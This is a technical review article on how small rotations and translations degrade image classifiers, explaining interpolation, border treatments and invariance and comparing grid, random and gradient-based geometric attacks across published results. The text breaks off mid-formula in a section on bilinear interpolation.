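# Small rotations and translations as adversarial attacks on image classifiers

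## Images, small transformations and what invariance means

Small rotations and translations are among the simplest adversarial attacks on image classifiers. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "golf ball" or "Tibetan terrier". Rotating a picture by a few degrees or shifting it by a few pixels rarely changes what a person would call it, but it can change the classifier's answer. An attacker who tries many angles and shifts and keeps the most damaging one can cause errors far more often than random movement does. Researchers have studied the effect since about 2015. Part of the interest is in security, but the same errors can also occur without an attacker, because cameras move and objects are seldom exactly centered in the frame.

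### What a classifier computes

A digital picture is a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. The classifier computes a score for each class from this grid, and the class with the highest score is its label for the picture. Most of the experiments use three image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes at 32 × 32 pixels. ImageNet is much larger, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and classifiers usually receive its pictures at 224 × 224 pixels.

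Many of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. A convolution slides a small grid of weights (a filter, perhaps 3 × 3) across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with large values where the image resembles the filter's pattern. Because the filter has the same weights at every position, an edge or an eye produces the same response in the top left corner as in the middle. A deep network stacks many of these layers, with a simple nonlinear function after each, and training sets the weights.

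Two further operations shrink the feature maps. Pooling replaces each small window of values with its maximum or average. Stride keeps only every s-th value, which saves a lot of computation. At the end, many networks average each feature map over all its positions (global average pooling) and compute the class scores from those averages.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a small example of how stride can make a layer's output sensitive to small shifts. Max-pooling the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 with windows of two and a stride of two produces the windows (0,0), (1,1), (0,0), (1,1) and the output 0 1 0 1. If the row shifts left by one place, to 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0, every window contains a 1 and the output becomes 1 1 1 1. This kind of distortion is called aliasing, and signal processing theory explains when it occurs.

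### Adversarial examples and the Lp ball

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, give the usual definition of an adversarial example. For a classifier C and an image x, it is a second image x′ that looks similar to x but receives a different label, so that C(x′) ≠ C(x). The difficulty is in "looks similar", since nobody has a formula for human perception. Most research substitutes a distance between pixel values and requires

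‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

for some small limit ε. The set of all images that satisfy this is the Lp ball around x. With p = 2 the distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values. With p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single pixel, so an attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε.

If ε is small enough, images inside the ball look alike. But Engstrom and colleagues point out that images that look alike can also be far apart, because a slight rotation or translation can be a large change in any of these norms. For example, shifting a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The two pictures look the same to a person, yet their L∞ distance is the greatest possible, so an L∞ ball large enough to include the shifted picture would include every other picture too.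 Real photographs have fewer sharp edges, but any strong edge causes the same problem. A guarantee or defence that covers a small Lp ball therefore need not cover a one-pixel shift.

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes norm-based perturbations, which change intensities and leave every pixel in place, from geometric ones, which move pixel values and interpolate between them. The two kinds of attack also differ in how many numbers they can adjust. A pixel attack on a 299 × 299 colour image can adjust 268,203, while a rotation combined with a translation has three.

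### Moving the pixels

Those three numbers are the angle θ and the shifts δu and δv. Put the origin at the centre of the image. Engstrom and colleagues first rotate the pixel at (u, v) about the centre and then shift it, which takes it to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

A rotation of 5° moves a pixel at (100, 0) to about (99.62, 8.72), and a shift of (3, −2) then moves it to (102.62, 6.72). Rotation displaces outer pixels more than inner ones, so calling an angle "small" is imprecise. The same 5° moves a pixel that is 100 places from the centre by nearly nine places, and a pixel that is 10 places from the centre by less than one. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the image's width in each direction.

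The new position usually falls between pixels. Moving each pixel forward would also leave gaps in some places and collisions in others, so software runs the calculation backwards. For every pixel of the output it finds the point in the original image from which the value should come, and reads off a value there. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, set out the routine that Engstrom and colleagues later used. The simplest rule copies the nearest original pixel. The more common rule, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four pixels around the point. If the point lies at column x and row y, and U(n, m) is the original value at row n and column m, the output value is

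V = Σ U(n, m) · max(0, 1 − |x − m|) · max(0, 1 − |y − n|)

The sum runs over the whole image, but a pixel one full column or row away from the point, or further, has weight zero. Suppose the point lies at column 4.3, row 7.6:

| Original pixel | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| column 4, row 7 | 100 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 28.0 |
| column 5, row 7 | 200 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 24.0 |
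| column 4, row 8 | 60 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 25.2 |
| column 5, row 8 | 40 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 7.2 |

The weights add up to 1 and the new pixel has the value 84.4. The nearest-pixel rule would have given 60.

Averaging neighbouring pixels blurs an image. If the one-pixel stripes from the earlier example move by half a pixel, each new pixel is half black and half white, and the picture turns a uniform grey. Rotating a photograph also blurs it slightly, so the blur could be partly responsible if the label changes. Whole-pixel shifts without rotation or resizing cause no blur, because one weight is then 1 and the other three are 0. Bilinear interpolation is also useful to attackers because its output varies continuously with the angle and the shift. Except at isolated points where the formula has a kink, a program can compute the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to both and use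 it to search for a transformation that increases the error.

### What fills the edge

When an image shifts to the right, a strip on its right side leaves the frame and an empty strip opens on the left. The literature has four main conventions for filling the empty strip, and a single row of pixels shows how they differ. Here the row 10 20 30 40 50 moves one place to the right.

| Treatment | Row after the shift | What enters on the left |
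|---|---|---|
| Black fill | 0 10 20 30 40 | a black pixel |
| Reflection | 20 10 20 30 40 | a mirror image of the pixels next to the edge |
| Cyclic shift | 50 10 20 30 40 | the pixel that left on the right |
| Crop shift | 5 10 20 30 40 | the next pixel of the real scene, here 5 |

Engstrom and colleagues used black fill in their main experiments, and it is also the common choice when training code crops images at random. It discards content, and a diagonal shift of three pixels removes about 18 per cent of a CIFAR-10 picture. To test whether this loss explains the classifier's errors, Engstrom and colleagues surrounded the pictures with a black margin wide enough that nothing left the frame, and trained classifiers on the enlarged pictures. Searching for bad angles and shifts still reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to under 7 per cent, which rules out lost content as the main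 cause. They also tried reflection as the fill. Networks trained with one kind of fill did significantly worse when tested with the other, so a network can come to depend on the fill it was trained with. Training on a random mixture of both roughly matched the better of the two.

A cyclic shift keeps every pixel, moving those pushed off one edge to the opposite edge. In Zhang's notation, for an image of height H and width W, the shifted image takes its value at row h and column w from row (h − Δh) mod H and column (w − Δw) mod W of the original. Zhang chose this shift for CIFAR-10 because it adds no new content at the border, so any change in the output must come from the network itself. Cyclic shifts also suit mathematical proofs, but no camera produces them.

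Turning a camera slightly changes the image much like a crop shift does, with part of the scene leaving on one side and a new part entering on the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitate this by resizing each ImageNet picture to 256 × 256, cutting out a 224 × 224 window and moving the window by a pixel. The method needs a larger picture to cut from, and the two crops differ by a thin strip of real content. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, explain that cropping may remove something the classifier needs, whereas placing the whole picture on a black background preserves everything but adds a border that is unusual in training photographs.

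The choice of border treatment can change how robust a network appears. A network called AFC is built so that cyclic shifts cannot change its output. Shifman and Weiss tested it with one-pixel crop shifts and let an adversary pick the direction. For about one image in ten, the network's internal representation changed enough to match a different nearest neighbour among other images of the same class. The label changed for just under 3 per cent of images. Robustness figures from experiments with different border treatments are therefore not directly comparable.

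### Invariance and equivariance

A function F is invariant to shifts if moving the input leaves the output as it was:

F(Shift(X)) = F(X)

It is equivariant if the output moves along with the input:

F(Shift(X)) = Shift(F(X))

The same definitions apply to rotations. A classifier should be invariant to small movements, since shifting a dog two pixels to the left doesn't change the correct label. Equivariance is the natural goal for its inner layers, because they record where things are.

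Equivariant layers can make a network's final features invariant. Azulay and Weiss argue that if every layer has a stride of one, shifting the image merely shifts each feature map. Global pooling adds up the values in each map, and the sum does not depend on their order, so the final features stay the same. The argument fails with a larger stride, because a layer may keep different values after a shift, as in Zhang's row of eight. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) lists boundary and padding effects, which arise because images are finite, as a separate way of losing invariance.

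A classifier can be invariant without being accurate, since one that answers "cat" to every image is perfectly invariant. Invariance can also refer to either a network's internal features or its label. Shifman and Weiss note that a network whose features provably stay the same under a shift will also keep its label, but the label can stay the same even when the features change a good deal.

Azulay and Weiss also distinguish between full and partial translation invariance, which matters for almost every attempted remedy. A *fully* invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, even if the pattern is unlike anything in its training data. Their example is a classifier that uses only an image's power spectrum, which records how much fine and coarse detail the image contains but not where it is. A *partially* invariant system does this only for patterns that are in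 its training data or similar to it. Their example is a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, trained on shifted copies of its training images. Partial invariance may be enough for a product that only processes well-framed photographs, but if a system is only partially invariant, a low failure rate on typical pictures is weak evidence about unusual ones.

### Why researchers expected invariance

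The expectation goes back to *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980), which described a forerunner of the convolutional network. It alternates two kinds of cell. "S-cells" detect features, and all the S-cells in one plane have the same input weights at different positions, much like a modern filter. Each "C-cell" responds if at least one S-cell in a small neighbourhood does, so a slight shift of the pattern leaves it active. Fukushima reported that after three rounds of this, the final response was "not affected by the pattern's position at all".

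The evidence for this strong claim was limited. Fukushima's main simulation had a 16 × 16 input and five patterns, the digits 0 to 4, each presented twenty times at random positions. The network also reduced the number of positions in each plane from 16 × 16 to one over successive layers, so it already contained the subsampling that causes trouble in later networks. The paper's introduction makes a weaker claim, that the response is "little affected" by position.

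Jaderberg and colleagues cautioned in 2015 that pooling windows are typically tiny, perhaps 2 × 2 pixels, so any invariance builds up only over many layers and does not extend to large transformations. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) still describes pooling layers as the common way to introduce invariance locally.

Training on random crops gave people a second reason for confidence, but it can ensure only partial invariance. Engineers normally crop each photograph at random during training, so a picture and its one-pixel translation are equally likely to appear. It seemed reasonable that a network would learn to treat them alike. Azulay and Weiss object that the training objective rewards invariance only on the training pictures.

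As far as Engstrom and colleagues know, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, were the first to observe that small rotations and translations can make neural networks misclassify images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image they searched for the smallest transformation that would change the label, and they always found one. They filled the exposed border with black and measured a transformation's size by how much the image's appearance changed on the way from the original to the transformed version. The transformations generally had to be larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 they tested a three-layer convolutional network with a 22.7 per cent error rate and allowed shifts, rotations and changes of scale in combination. For images of average robustness or below, the transformed image was hardly distinguishable from the original. Their search measures how far an image must move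 before its label changes. Measuring how many images fail within a fixed range of angles and shifts requires a different kind of search.

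## Worst-case search experiments: how far accuracy falls

For each image, Engstrom and colleagues searched for any combination of rotation and shift, within limits set in advance, that made the classifier wrong. They allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the image's width, which was 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on the 299 × 299 ImageNet images. They searched an evenly spaced grid of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, for a total of 775 combinations. Neighbouring angles were 2° apart, and neighbouring ImageNet shifts were 12 pixels apart.

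An image counts as correct under the grid search only if the classifier labels all 775 versions correctly. The original image is one of the 775, so grid accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy. For comparison, Engstrom and colleagues measured random accuracy, which is accuracy under a transformation drawn at random from the same range.

### Results for standard networks

Engstrom and colleagues tested classifiers that were near the state of the art for their time. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and residual networks, which are convolutional networks with shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ImageNet network was ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer model. Standard training for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet already included random crops.

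| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Random accuracy | Grid accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

The search found transformations that caused misclassification for 74 per cent of the images that the network had originally classified correctly on MNIST, 97 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 59 per cent on ImageNet. The difference between random and searched transformations is largest on MNIST, where random ones lower accuracy by about 5 percentage points and the worst ones lower it by 73. Testing only random transformations would have made the MNIST network look nearly invariant to rotation and translation.

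Engstrom and colleagues then repeated the measurements with rotation alone and translation alone.

| Dataset | Random rotation | Grid rotation | Random shift | Grid shift | Grid, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 71.0% | 98.6% | 89.8% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 24.7% | 88.5% | 66.2% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 67.9% | 45.0% | 73.2% | 60.4% | 31.4% |

Rotation reduced accuracy more than translation on all three datasets, but this depends on the limits set for each. A 30° rotation moves a point 75 pixels from the centre of an ImageNet image by about 39 pixels, which is further than the largest diagonal shift in the grid.

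Searching over rotations and translations together must lower accuracy at least as much as searching over either alone, because the combined grid contains the pure rotations and the pure translations. On MNIST, the combined search lowers accuracy by 73.3 points, compared with 28.3 for rotation alone and 9.5 for translation alone. The separate searches can account for at most 37.8 points of that loss, even if no digit is misclassified in both. At least 35 per cent of the test digits were therefore classified correctly under every rotation and every translation in the separate searches, and misclassified only when both were applied together. A likely explanation is that the rotation lowers the score of the correct class without quite changing the label, and the translation then lowers it enough to change the label. The combined search also has many more chances to find a failure, because it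 tries 775 grid points instead of a few dozen.

The same arithmetic is inconclusive for the other two datasets. On ImageNet, the separate losses of 31.0 and 15.5 points add up to slightly more than the combined loss of 44.5, and on CIFAR-10 the sum also exceeds the combined loss. Some images are probably vulnerable to each kind of movement on its own, in which case others must be vulnerable only to the two together, but the totals alone can't establish this.

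### Which transformations fool an image

Accuracy under random transformations also gives a rough idea of how many transformations cause errors. If random draws are representative of the grid, the MNIST network misclassifies an average digit at about 45 of the 775 grid points. Yet it misclassifies 74 per cent of digits at one or more points. On CIFAR-10 the average is about 300 points, which helps to explain why the network classifies so few images correctly at every point.

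Images vary widely around these averages. Engstrom and colleagues counted the failures for each image and found that most failed under only a few transformations, while a significant fraction failed at 20 per cent or more of the grid points. On MNIST, this second group included about a tenth of the digits that the network had originally classified correctly. An attacker needs only a few guesses to fool the network on such a digit, and an accidental movement of the same size also has a good chance of fooling it.

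Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the rotation angles that fooled the ImageNet classifiers for 50 random pictures. These angles formed scattered groups with safe angles between them, so a classifier can get a picture wrong at a moderate angle and right again at a larger one. Testing only the two ends of a range would therefore miss many failures. The scatter also hampers attacks that follow the gradient, because they can stop at a minor peak in the loss.

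### Lost content and artificial borders

Lost content or black borders could confuse a classifier that would otherwise tolerate the rotation or translation. The control with a wide black margin only partly separates these explanations, and its results differ between the datasets.

| Dataset and frame | Clean | Grid shift | Grid rotation | Grid, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary frame | 92.6% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
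| CIFAR-10, black margin | 91.8% | 83.4% | 12.4% | 6.6% |
| ImageNet, ordinary frame | 76.0% | 60.4% | 45.0% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, black margin | 73.6% | 28.0% | 23.8% | 15.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the margin reduced the accuracy lost to shifts alone from 26 points to 8, so lost content may explain much of the damage from shifts on these tiny pictures. It doesn't explain the damage from rotation, which increased when the whole picture stayed in view. On ImageNet, the margin made every result worse, and the accuracy lost to shifts alone tripled from about 15 points to 46. These comparisons don't isolate the margin's effect, because Engstrom and colleagues trained separate networks on the enlarged pictures. Even so, the combined search over rotations and shifts greatly reduced accuracy when no content was lost.

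The margin is also black, so this control can't rule out an effect of black borders. The reflection fill tests for one. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, reflection raised accuracy under random movement from 60.8 to 66.4 per cent but lowered accuracy under grid search from 8.1 to 5.4 per cent. Black corners therefore account for some of the errors under random movement but none of the drop under grid search. The 8.1 per cent for black fill doesn't match the 2.8 per cent in the main results, although the appendix describes the same setup, so only the comparison between the two fills is reliable.

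A mirrored border is still not something a camera would record. *Lost in Translation: Modern Image Classifiers still degrade even under simple Translations* (2022), a workshop paper unrelated to Shifman and Weiss's work of the same main title, used ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet data in which outlines mark the pixels that belong to the object. The search used these outlines to reject any rotation or translation that cut off part of the object, and it also excluded pictures with black padding, so every candidate was a natural image with the whole object in view.

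Keeping a rotated frame inside the photograph can require a zoom. If a square frame turns by an angle θ inside a square photograph, its side can be at most 1/(cos θ + sin θ) of the photograph's, which is 86 per cent at 10° and 73 per cent at 30°. The zoom makes the object appear larger, so the change of scale may contribute to an error.

The workshop paper's abstract reports a "consistent drop in accuracy" across a large set of classifiers but doesn't give its size. This is good evidence that damaging rotations and translations exist among natural pictures too. It doesn't show whether the losses are anywhere near as large as those Engstrom and colleagues found with their grid search, where cut-off objects and black corners could have contributed to the errors.

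### What a grid search can and cannot establish

Grid accuracy is an upper limit on true worst-case accuracy. An image that a classifier labels correctly for every transformation in the range will also pass at the 775 grid points, but an image that passes at those points may fail somewhere between them. In symbols, if G is the grid and S the full range,

accuracy under the worst of G ≥ accuracy under the worst of S

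On CIFAR-10, the grid search could overstate worst-case accuracy by at most 2.8 percentage points, because only 2.8 per cent of images were still classified correctly. On ImageNet, the grid search shows only that the true figure is between zero and 31.4 per cent. The ImageNet grid skips every shift between 1 and 11 pixels, and the damaging angles are scattered, so some failures probably fall in the gaps. Searches with different numbers of points are also hard to compare, because adding points can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it.

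The width of the range is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in *small* rotations, because a 30° turn is obvious at a glance. *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (2022) reports measurements at fixed angles for an ImageNet classifier with a clean accuracy of 78.3 per cent. Rotating every picture by 5° lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, 10° by 1.2, 25° by about 5, and 45° by over 12. Some of the accuracy loss in the grid experiments therefore probably comes from the outer part of the range, where even rotations not chosen as the worst case begin to reduce accuracy.

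Most of the loss in accuracy comes from searching for the worst rotation or shift for each image. A fixed 25° rotation lowers accuracy by about 5 points, whereas searching over ±30° lowered the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet network by 31. Fixed shifts of 15 per cent of the image's width or height lower accuracy by between 1.3 and 1.8 points, whereas searching over shifts only about half as large lowered it by 15.5. These comparisons are rough because the networks are different, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much. Engstrom and colleagues' main results don't include a search limited to a few degrees, so evidence about narrow ranges has to come from later work.

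### Later searches over newer networks

Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang (2021) broadened the attacks to 24 physical transformations, including changes in geometry, lighting and colour, and weather effects. Attacks based on each of them significantly reduced the accuracy of neural networks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the closest successor to the original grid experiment in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*. They searched over rotation, translation and scaling together for 18 ImageNet classifiers, allowing rotations of ±20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels in each direction and scale changes of up to 10 per cent.

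The program GeoRobust treats the allowed angles, shifts and scales as a four-dimensional box. It tests the transformation at the centre, splits the box into thirds along its sides, tests the new centres, and keeps splitting the parts that seem most likely to contain a worse transformation. On a ResNet-50 this took about 4.5 seconds per image. The program also uses the steepest changes seen so far to estimate how much worse the untested transformations could be. An image counts as verified if the correct class would still rank first in that estimated worst case. If the estimate is sound, true worst-case accuracy lies between the share of images verified and the accuracy under the worst transformations the search found.

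ViT, Swin, XCiT and BEiT in the table are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and combine information across them through a mechanism called attention.

| Classifier | Clean | Worst found | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |
| ViT (16-pixel patches) | 81.4% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
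| Swin | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| XCiT | 76.8% | 40.4% | 20.6% |
| Large BEiT | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

All 18 classifiers lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy, the median loss was about 38 points, and seven lost more than half of their accuracy. Clean accuracy did not predict the loss well, as Swin and ResNet-101 show. The last two columns differ by only a few points for some networks, but by more than 20 for ResNet-50 and Swin. For those two, the search may have missed many failures, or the estimate may be too pessimistic.

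Wang and colleagues also ran an ordinary grid search on a ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 74 per cent. Accuracy fell to 58 per cent under rotation, 59 per cent under translation and 46 per cent when both were combined with scaling. The loss from rotation is about half the loss Engstrom and colleagues found for their ResNet-50, which fits with the narrower range of ±20°, though the training may also have differed. The ResNet-50 in the table kept an accuracy of 54 per cent under the same combined limits, so results for one architecture vary even within the paper by Wang and colleagues.

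In *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023), Ding, Soselia and colleagues searched over shifts without rotation. They tried 30 shifts of up to 15 pixels on each of 2,000 ImageNet pictures and kept the worst one for each picture. Accuracy fell from 75.5 to 53.8 per cent for a small ViT and from 80.6 to 62.4 per cent for Twins-B, a transformer variant. They warn that the result depends on how many pictures must share one shift. The attack is much weaker with batches of 64, because the same shift has to be bad for the whole batch.

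Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested all 169 combinations of whole-pixel cyclic shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction. The search reduced the accuracy of the standard XCiT-Small from 82.0 to 70.9 per cent, and that of the smaller XCiT-Nano from 70.4 to 50.9. These shifts are less than 3 per cent of the image's width. They neither blur the image nor remove any of it, so those effects can't explain the drop, although cyclic wrapping does create an unnatural seam where opposite edges meet. Accuracy also fell in a test that used crop shifts instead and added Swin, ViT and a hybrid called CvT, with the plain ViT losing the most. So, at least for translation, a search over a narrower range than Engstrom and colleagues used can still reduce accuracy considerably.

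The best evidence for rotations of only a few degrees comes from *IGAff* (Echim, Preda and colleagues, 2025). Its affine attack combines rotations of up to 3° with shifts of up to 5 per cent of the image's size, scaling of up to 5 per cent and a shear that slants the picture by up to 1°. The paper also introduces a "genetic" attack, which repeatedly modifies several candidate pictures, exchanges rows of pixels between them and keeps the most damaging. The table shows the paper's results on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 200 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels, enlarged to 224 × 224 for these tests.

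| Classifier | Clean | Affine attack | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.0% | 52.7% | 27.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.2% | 57.0% | 29.4% |
| Swin V2 | 83.6% | 74.5% | 33.7% |
| ViT | 85.4% | 81.2% | 30.8% |

The genetic attack's results are weak evidence about the effect of geometry alone, even though the attack looks far stronger. Each time it modifies a candidate, it both moves the pixels and adds random noise to them. Each round starts from the previous winner, so the noise and movement can build up over the seven rounds, and a picture could in principle turn by as much as 21°. Exchanging rows of pixels can also leave a visible break across the picture.

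The affine attack is purely geometric, but its search is weak. Echim and colleagues apply a different random transformation to each picture in a batch of up to 32, measure the average loss over the batch, and repeat this seven times. They keep the whole batch with the highest average, so they discard a picture's most damaging version if it came up in a round that was mild for the others. True worst-case accuracy within these limits must be lower than the table shows, possibly by a lot. The two convolutional networks still lost 18 points with rotations no larger than 3°. This is the clearest sign that the effect doesn't depend on large angles, though scaling and shear contributed to it.

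All four architectures in that experiment date from 2021 or earlier, and work on newer models has measured other things. Shifman and Weiss tested large pretrained models, but only with one-pixel shifts. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) covers a grid of shifts on ImageNet, but it averages the losses over the grid and studies variants of VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tests whether current vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, can recognise that two images show the same content after a rotation or a change of scale. Rotation was consistently the hardest, but the task differs from classification, and the experiment doesn't search for the most damaging small angle. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a worst-case search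 over rotation and translation together on an image classifier or vision-language model released in 2025 or 2026.

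## Why exhaustive search beats gradient attacks

Attacks on pixel values usually follow the gradient, because a single calculation shows how to change every pixel to increase the classifier's error. The same method can be applied to rotations and shifts, which also have gradients. Engstrom and colleagues found that it did much worse than the cruder method of testing a grid of 775 versions of every picture, and worse even than ten random guesses.

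### The three attacks

All three attacks look for an angle and a pair of shifts that give a high loss, a number that grows as the classifier assigns a lower probability to the correct class. If T(x; δu, δv, θ) is the transformed image, y its correct label and L the loss, the problem is

max L(T(x; δu, δv, θ), y) over all allowed δu, δv and θ

The gradient attack starts from a random angle, horizontal shift and vertical shift. At each step, it uses the gradient of the loss to move these three parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then resets any that have left the allowed range to the nearest limit. It takes 200 steps, each 0.01 times the parameter range. For CIFAR-10, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) gives the corresponding step sizes as 0.3° and 0.03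 pixels. The attack can therefore travel from one end of the range to the other in 200 steps, so it doesn't fail because its steps are too few or too small to cover the range.

The grid search tries all 775 combinations, while worst-of-10 draws ten random ones and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst.

Each step of the gradient attack needs a forward pass through the network to compute the scores and a backward pass to compute the gradient, for a total of 400 passes. The grid search needs 775 forward passes, and worst-of-10 needs ten. The gradient attack also requires access to the network's weights, whereas anyone who can submit images and see the outputs can run the other two.

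*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents a software library whose grid search differs from this one. It applies the same rotation and shift to every image in a batch, which makes the attack weaker when the batch has more than one image.

### What each attack achieved

The table shows the accuracy that remained after each attack, with a single random draw for comparison.

| Network | One random draw | Gradient attack | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
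|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet, standard | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 58.3% | 33.2% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, trained on random rotations and shifts | 68.6% | 66.1% | 50.6% | 32.9% |

On the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the gradient attack did about as well as one random draw. This is surprising because the attack starts from a random draw and then takes 200 steps to improve on it. If the loss had risen steadily, wrong answers would rarely have turned back into right ones, and accuracy should have ended up clearly lower than after a random draw alone. On many images, therefore, the steps can't have kept increasing the loss for long. A step of fixed length can jump over a narrow peak in the loss and land at a lower point on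 the other side.

Worst-of-10 beat the gradient attack on all 13 networks that Engstrom and colleagues compared, using a fortieth of the passes. The network in the last row of the table classified 66.05 per cent of pictures correctly after the gradient attack, slightly more than the 65.96 per cent it got right on unmoved pictures.

Following the gradient sometimes helps. It lowered accuracy by 14 points more than a random draw on the standard MNIST network, and by 25 points more on the CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ attacks. Such training may make the loss change more smoothly, which would help a gradient attack. But the MNIST network trained in the same way doesn't fit this explanation well. The gradient attack left its accuracy at 81.2 per cent, only 7 points lower than a random draw did, while the grid search left it at 1.2 per cent.

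### Why ten guesses go so far

If a share q of the allowed transformations fools the classifier on some picture, a random draw misses with probability 1 − q. The chance that at least one of k independent draws succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If 20 per cent of an image's possible rotations and translations fool the classifier, ten independent random tries have a 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent, chance of finding at least one that does. A significant fraction of images are at least this vulnerable. Random tries are much less likely to find failures that are rare.

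| Share of transformations that fool the classifier | Chance that 10 draws succeed | Draws needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 11 |
| 5% | 40% | 45 |
| 1% | 10% | 230 |
| 1 in 775 | 1.3% | 1,784 |

The formula applies to one picture at a time, and using the average q for a whole dataset badly underestimates accuracy. A random transformation fools the standard CIFAR-10 network 39 per cent of the time. If every picture had q = 0.39, ten draws would leave 0.7 per cent accuracy, but the measured accuracy was 20.1 per cent. For ImageNet, the same calculation predicts 1 per cent, but the measured accuracy was 47.8 per cent. Vulnerability must therefore vary widely between pictures. Some fail under most transformations, probably including many that the classifier got wrong to begin with, and others fail under few or none.

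On MNIST, the worst-of-10 attack left accuracy at 73 per cent and grid search left it at 26 per cent, so nearly half of all digits had a damaging transformation that ten random draws missed. Finding these transformations reliably requires searching the whole range.

### The shape of the loss

To find out why the gradient attack failed, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of a few randomly chosen images against rotation and left–right shift. Climbing the gradient works well when the loss has one broad peak, but the plots showed many separate peaks, many of them low. Once the attack reaches a low peak, every small step leads downhill, so it stays there even if a much higher peak lies a few degrees away. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the slope is too close to zero to guide the attack much.

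Gradient methods work well for pixel attacks, even though the loss surfaces there are also complicated. Engstrom and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pixel attacks reached different peaks of similar height, so it hardly mattered which one an attack found. They suspect that rotations and translations behave differently because they have so few parameters. A point is a peak only if the loss falls in every available direction. With three parameters, an attack can easily get stuck at a low peak, while a pixel attack has far more directions to try and can usually find one that still raises the loss. This explanation is plausible, but the plots don't test it directly, because they show only two parameters at a time and include no pixel attack.

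The small number of parameters also makes a grid search feasible. Trying only two values for each of the 268,203 numbers in a 299 × 299 colour image would mean testing 2^268,203 pictures. Even a few extra parameters make the grid much larger, though. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) extended the attack to six parameters by adding a shear and separate horizontal and vertical scaling. A grid with 31 angles and five values for each of the other parameters would have 96,875 points per picture.

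### The kink in bilinear interpolation

Some of the roughness comes from the rule that computes the new pixel values. For example, three pixels in a row might have the values 40, 100 and 60. Moving the reading point right from the middle pixel by a distance t, up to one pixel, gives a value of 100 − 40t, and moving it left by t gives 100 − 60t. The slope is therefore +60 on the left side of the pixel and −40 on the right. No single slope is correct at the pixel itself, but a program that computes gradients still has to return one.

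Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, analysed this kink. For a reading point that moves by t, with negative t meaning left, the change in value is

t · (right − left)/2 + |t| · (right − 2 · middle + left)/2

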